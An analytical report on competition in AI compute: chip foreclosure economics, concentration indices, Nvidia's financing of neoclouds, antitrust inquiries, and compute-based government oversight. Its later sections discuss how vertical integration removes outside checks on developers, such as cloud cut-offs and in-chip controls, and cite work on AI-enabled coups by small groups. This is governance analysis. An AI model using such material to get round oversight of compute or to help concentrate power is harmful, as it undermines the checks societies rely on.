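Cutting off a rival's chip supply, or foreclosure, is more profitable when chips are scarce, because the rival can't replace them and the supplier can resell them for almost the same profit. If chips are plentiful, the rival soon replaces most of the lost compute, while the supplier struggles to find other buyers. During a shortage, foreclosure is profitable if more than about 8 percent of the rival's lost revenue moves to the supplier. That threshold rises to 23 percent if the supplier also owns 15 percent of the rival.

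Google is in roughly this position with Anthropic, as its supplier, shareholder and competitor. It has good reasons to keep supplying Anthropic. Breaking a long contract would be expensive and would alarm other TPU customers, and many people who gave up Claude would probably go to OpenAI instead of Google. So far Google has kept selling TPUs to Anthropic even while short of compute itself.

A supplier could disadvantage a rival more quietly by delivering the newest chips to its own researchers first, or by raising prices when a contract is renewed. Outsiders would struggle to recognize this as foreclosure, since ordinary scarcity also causes delays and higher prices.

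The incentive to foreclose grows as the number of competitors falls. If only two frontier developers remained, the supplier might win 80 percent of its rival's lost revenue. Its gain in the last column would then be $9.6 billion instead of $3 billion, compared with losses of $2.8 billion. Chip control is therefore more dangerous to competition in a market that is already concentrated for other reasons.

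Nvidia has less reason than an integrated company to weaken a developer because it has no leading frontier model. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026), citing Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia told some cloud companies it would rather they spread their capacity among several smaller AI firms than sell it to one large buyer. This makes commercial sense, since small customers have less bargaining power. A small developer might be worse off if integrated companies replaced Nvidia as its supplier. But Nvidia is also moving into models. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) reports that Nvidia is in talks about buying, or investing more in, Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already backs.

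### Owners that supply their rivals

Integrated companies currently supply rivals far more than they refuse them. After Anthropic ordered a million of Google's TPUs, Patel and colleagues named Meta, xAI, OpenAI and the startup Safe Superintelligence as other possible customers. SpaceX rents compute to both Google and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, yet it also rents from SpaceX. One likely reason is that Google has had trouble finding powered buildings for its chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that power was Google's main bottleneck, and that agreeing on terms with a new data-center company sometimes took three years. Designing chips doesn't solve this problem, whereas SpaceX is good at building quickly.

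Selling TPUs spreads compute mainly among large developers. Patel and colleagues point out that Google did not give outside customers the internal software tools that make TPUs easy to use. Anthropic's former Google engineers could manage without those tools, but a new developer with 20 engineers would get less computation from the same chip.

Renting chips to a rival can make the frontier more concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for the five developers in Epoch AI's December 2025 estimates is 2,219, based on each company's share of the compute all five used. Moving Colossus 1 (300,000 H100-equivalents) from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the index to 2,359, because the smallest user gives up chips to a larger one. SpaceX has added capacity since then, so its AI business may not have shrunk. But the deal helped an existing leader grow and did not bring in a new competitor.

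In-house chips have restrained Nvidia's prices more clearly than its sales. Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory rose by half in 2025, even though Google and Amazon were using their own chips on a large scale. If OpenAI's Jalapeño and its successors reach high volumes, they could begin to reduce Nvidia's share, but most of that volume isn't due until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

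A new factory spreads compute more widely only if it relieves a shortage. While memory is scarce, a developer with its own logic factory has to outbid other companies for memory, which leaves less for their chips. If the factory also makes memory, the developer could keep every chip it produces without reducing its rivals' supply.

### A less concentrated chip market can mean a more concentrated frontier

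Chip designers and frontier AI developers are in different markets, and concentration can fall in one while it rises in the other. A smaller share for Nvidia, which people often treat as good news for competition in AI, could therefore coincide with more concentration among frontier developers.

In a hypothetical market, four AI developers at first each use 25 of the world's 100 units of AI chips. A merchant chipmaker designs 80 units, a smaller merchant designs 10, and developer A designs 10 for itself. Developer A then expands its chip program, and developer B starts one. Scarce memory keeps total output at 100, so the new in-house chips displace merchant ones.

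| Share of the market, % | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips designed** | | |
| Large merchant | 80 | 50 |
| Small merchant | 10 | 5 |
| Developer A | 10 | 25 |
| Developer B | 0 | 20 |
| *Concentration index* | *6,600* | *3,550* |
| **Chips used** | | |
| Developer A | 25 | 40 |
| Developer B | 25 | 35 |
| Developer C | 25 | 15 |
| Developer D | 25 | 10 |
| *Concentration index* | *2,500* | *3,150* |

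*Invented example.*

The chip market's index falls by almost half. But A and B still buy 15 units each from the merchants, in addition to the chips they design, which leaves only 25 units for C and D together. The frontier goes from the equivalent of four equal developers to about three.

If A and B then sell 25 of their 45 in-house units to C and D, all four developers can again have 25 units each. The index for chip use returns to 2,500, while the index for chip design stays at 3,550. C and D appear to be back where they started, and only the merchants appear to have lost business. But C and D now depend on two competitors, which the index does not measure. Cen and colleagues argue for mapping the links between companies because a company's power comes partly from who relies on it for scarce inputs, which market share doesn't show.

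Even a high index does not prove harm. The economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu cites, points out that concentration can rise because an efficient company wins customers. If A's chips let it offer a better model at a lower price, users gain, at least as long as C and D can still challenge it.

### Who owns the world's compute

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but they miss some owners.

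Other owners' compute did not shrink. If the world's stock grew fivefold over this period, for example, the compute outside the five hyperscalers grew almost fourfold. The five are far from a monopoly. Google holds about 25 percent, and if the other four split their combined 46 percent equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the index, well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

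In-house chips explain only part of the increase. Google gets most of its compute from its own designs, but the other hyperscalers still rely mainly on Nvidia. All five had enough money to buy chips and somewhere to put them. The figures also measure ownership rather than use. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the rankings with rented chips, although this leaves them exposed when their contracts end.

### Nvidia's money and its customers' choices

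Nvidia supports cloud companies that compete with the hyperscalers, including many neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia's role to a central bank's. Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease computing infrastructure, and helped arrange $500 billion in financing for its customers from large US financial institutions, according to The American Bazaar.

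Critics say this money keeps other companies' chips out of data centers. Patel and colleagues named seven neoclouds that Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, and described TPUs, AMD's GPUs and another company's network switches as off limits to them. They did not publish a contract containing such a restriction. They based their argument on incentives, since a neocloud that buys from a competitor might receive Nvidia's newest chips later than others.

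The rule has at least one exception. Crusoe, which Nvidia had backed, said in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD chips. That is a small amount in this industry, so it does not refute the broader claim.

Financing can have a similar effect to an exclusive contract. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for servers at 8 percent interest because Nvidia guarantees the loan, and would otherwise pay 12 percent. The guarantee saves the neocloud $400 million a year, or $2 billion over a five-year loan repaid at the end. If another chipmaker offers no guarantee, its equally good servers have to cost about an eighth less, or $8.75 billion, to compete.

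Nvidia went further in July 2026 with its AI Compute Partnership. Nvidia promised to rent back capacity that a neocloud could not sell, in exchange for a share of the revenue. It also told some participants to rent only to customers it had approved. Some cloud companies objected, and Nvidia's own employees worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia paused some of the deals in August, The American Bazaar reports. A spokesperson for Nvidia said the business model was still in place and would continue to evolve.

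Google can use its credit in the same way. A data-center lease usually lasts 15 years or more, but a GPU cluster is useful for only four or five, so landlords and lenders worry that a young cloud company will fail before the lease ends. Google promised to step in if Fluidstack, which runs TPUs for Anthropic, could not pay its rent. Patel and colleagues write that such guarantees then became the standard way to finance these deals. The guarantee gave Google a way around the neoclouds tied to Nvidia, so at least two companies can now use their credit to win the loyalty of cloud companies, which a chip startup without a large balance sheet can't do.

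Some investment is also circular, as when a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on its chips. Cen and colleagues note that some of these loops are a sign of a healthy industry, while others may indicate market concentration or anticompetitive behavior. Patel and colleagues consider the criticism of Nvidia misplaced and see its investments mainly as a substitute for price cuts. But the difference matters to competitors, because an investment helps only the companies Nvidia chooses, whereas a price cut helps every customer.

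### What competition authorities have done

| Authority | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales methods, investments and deals | Inquiry under way in October 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff report, January 2025 |
| European Commission | Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai | Approved, December 2024 |
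| European Commission | Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Investigation opened, November 2025 |
| French competition authority | Nvidia | Investigation near its end, July 2026 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Four partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers | Closed without remedies, 2024 and 2025 |
| China's market regulator | Nvidia's compliance with merger conditions | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, September 2025 |

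*US and French steps on Nvidia from Stan and Stanciuc, the others from the authorities' announcements.*

The US inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden. According to Stan, it covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured buyers. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, cites a November news report that three Justice Department matters could involve Nvidia, including an antitrust inquiry, but this adds little to what Reuters had already reported.

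Officials are also examining two newer Nvidia deals. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designed competing inference chips, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department wants to know whether the companies chose this structure to avoid a merger review. Nvidia also plans to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.9 billion. Officials have asked whether Nvidia could "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

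France may be the first to rule on Nvidia's conduct. Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023, and in 2024 the French competition authority warned that AI developers depended heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software. The authority's head of investigations said in July that the case was nearly finished but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). China's preliminary finding concerns promises that Nvidia made in 2020 to get approval for its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The Chinese regulator announced the finding during trade talks with the United States, so it may have been partly a bargaining tool.

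The Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, and that some partners received sensitive business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch and for competitors to get compute, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Some of these ties have since loosened. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with compute.

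The UK authority looked at the same three partnerships and at Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral. None met the legal test for a merger review. In OpenAI's case, the authority decided that Microsoft had influence over the company but had not gained control of it. That decision was about jurisdiction, so it doesn't show that the partnership is harmless.

Antitrust law can reach some foreign chip companies, so Akimitsu goes too far in arguing that it can't reach the most concentrated steps of chip production because foreign companies or states control them. Samsung and Hynix both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British chip designer whose technology many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia dropped the deal two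 months later. The Arm case is the clearest precedent for foreclosure because the agency's main concern was that Nvidia would deny rivals an input they needed.

Competition law is weaker against a company that gains its position without a cartel or an acquisition. ASML's monopoly in EUV machines is legal because ASML gained it by developing a machine that nobody else could make. Merger review doesn't cover a developer that starts its own chip program or builds its own factory. Google didn't need a competition authority's approval to create the TPU, and SpaceX and Tesla don't need it to build Terafab. An authority could act only later, if the owner abused a dominant position, and by then rivals might already have left the market.

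Competition authorities are paying more attention to AI's inputs, and France hosted a G7 competition summit on them in Paris on December 4 (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the cases opened so far concern merchant chips, cloud services and investments, and none involves a frontier developer that makes its own chips.

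### Compute as a point of control for governments

Some researchers value concentration in the chip supply chain because it makes AI easier to regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments could use compute to learn who is developing powerful AI, direct resources toward useful projects and enforce rules. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but large data centers are detectable, regulators can count chips, and suppliers can withhold them from particular users. Very few companies can produce the chips. They also warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small users alone.

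Later work has questioned how well training compute indicates a model's risk or capability. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model can become more capable by using more compute while it answers, which a limit on training compute would miss. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations supports both objections, because a rule that applied only above that level would not have covered those models. Counting a company's chips is still useful, because the same chips run experiments, training and inference.

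Another proposal, from Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), is for cloud companies to verify customers' identities, keep records of large training runs and cut off developers that break the law. This works only if the cloud company and the developer are separate. Google DeepMind already gets compute from its parent company, and a developer that owns its data centers would likewise have no outside company to perform these checks.

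| Possible outside check | Developer rents | Developer designs and owns chips | Developer also owns the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company can cut it off | Yes | No | No |
| Separate chip designer can count sales or build in controls | Yes | No | No |
| Foundry knows the design and the volume | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory makers know how much it buys | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, unless it makes its own |
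| ASML can withhold machines and service | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
| Officials can see its power use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Simplified. Contracts and secrecy rules limit what each company can disclose.*

A developer that designs its own chips removes fewer outside checks than one that owns a factory. TSMC still makes OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, so a government could learn how many are produced. But some proposals for regulating compute put controls inside the chip, for example to confirm its location or to stop it from joining an unauthorized cluster. Nvidia has no frontier model to protect from such controls, whereas a developer that designs its own chips would have to restrict itself. An outside inspector would need access to the developer's design to check that the controls worked.

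If an AI developer owned its factory, there would also be no foundry records to consult, so outsiders would have to estimate production from what the factory buys. The number of EUV machines sets an upper limit on output. On the assumptions used earlier for a process with 20 EUV layers, one machine can handle 43,800 wafers a year, or about 2.3 million working dies at 64 large dies per wafer and a yield of 82 percent. Memory purchases give a tighter estimate, since a chip designed with eight HBM stacks can't work without them. If Terafab makes its own memory as planned, outsiders will no longer have those purchases to count.

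ASML would keep considerable influence even after delivering its machines, because they need spare parts and regular service from its engineers. The Dutch government controls ASML's exports, which gives it some say over a factory in Texas. But it is hard to imagine the Netherlands using this power against an American company that was obeying American law, so in practice governments could use this check mainly when they agree with each other.

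Electricity use is the hardest part of a large AI data center to hide. At 1.25 kilowatts each, a million AI chips draw 1.25 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A data center of that size needs grid connections or its own power plant, and satellites can photograph it. SpaceX's plan to put data centers in orbit would avoid the grid. Governments would still have to license the launches and radio frequencies, but inspectors couldn't visit the chips.

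### One company with models, chips and factories

A more extreme worry is that a single company might no longer need anyone's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that very capable AI could let a small group seize power, because it could replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose refusal has stopped such attempts before. Their main concern was who controls the AI systems. Owning chip factories would add to the danger because fewer outside suppliers could refuse to cooperate.

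No company is close to that position. Even if Terafab meets its schedule, it will need Intel's process, ASML's machines and equipment from many other firms. SpaceXAI also relies on Nvidia for training. Since December 2025, no frontier developer has been shown to use more than a modest share of the world's compute, and SpaceXAI was the smallest of the five that Epoch AI measured. The worry is that in the 2030s a developer could have both working factories and AI good enough to run them.

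Supporters of integration can reply that a huge factory is easy to see and regulate. Terafab would take years to build and would depend on local permits, water and power. Its owners couldn't move it to another country if they disliked a new law. The US government can also inspect a factory in Texas much more easily than one in Taiwan, and a blockade can't cut off access to it.

But officials who can see a factory may not know how its owner uses the chips, and they may not want to interfere. Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu discusses, argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power. A government that depends on one plant for its most advanced chips, perhaps including those its military uses, will hesitate to close it. Other countries would have even less influence, because Taiwan and South Korea have less to bargain with when a Texas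 company makes its chips in Texas.

Governments have the most leverage before a factory opens, when its owner still wants permits and subsidies. The US CHIPS Act set a precedent by barring companies that accepted its subsidies from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. Texas or the federal government could require the owner of a subsidized factory to report its output, admit inspectors or offer part of its capacity to other developers. The last condition would also help competition. In the four-developer example, concentration at the frontier returned to its original level once A and B sold a little over half of their in-house chips to C and D.
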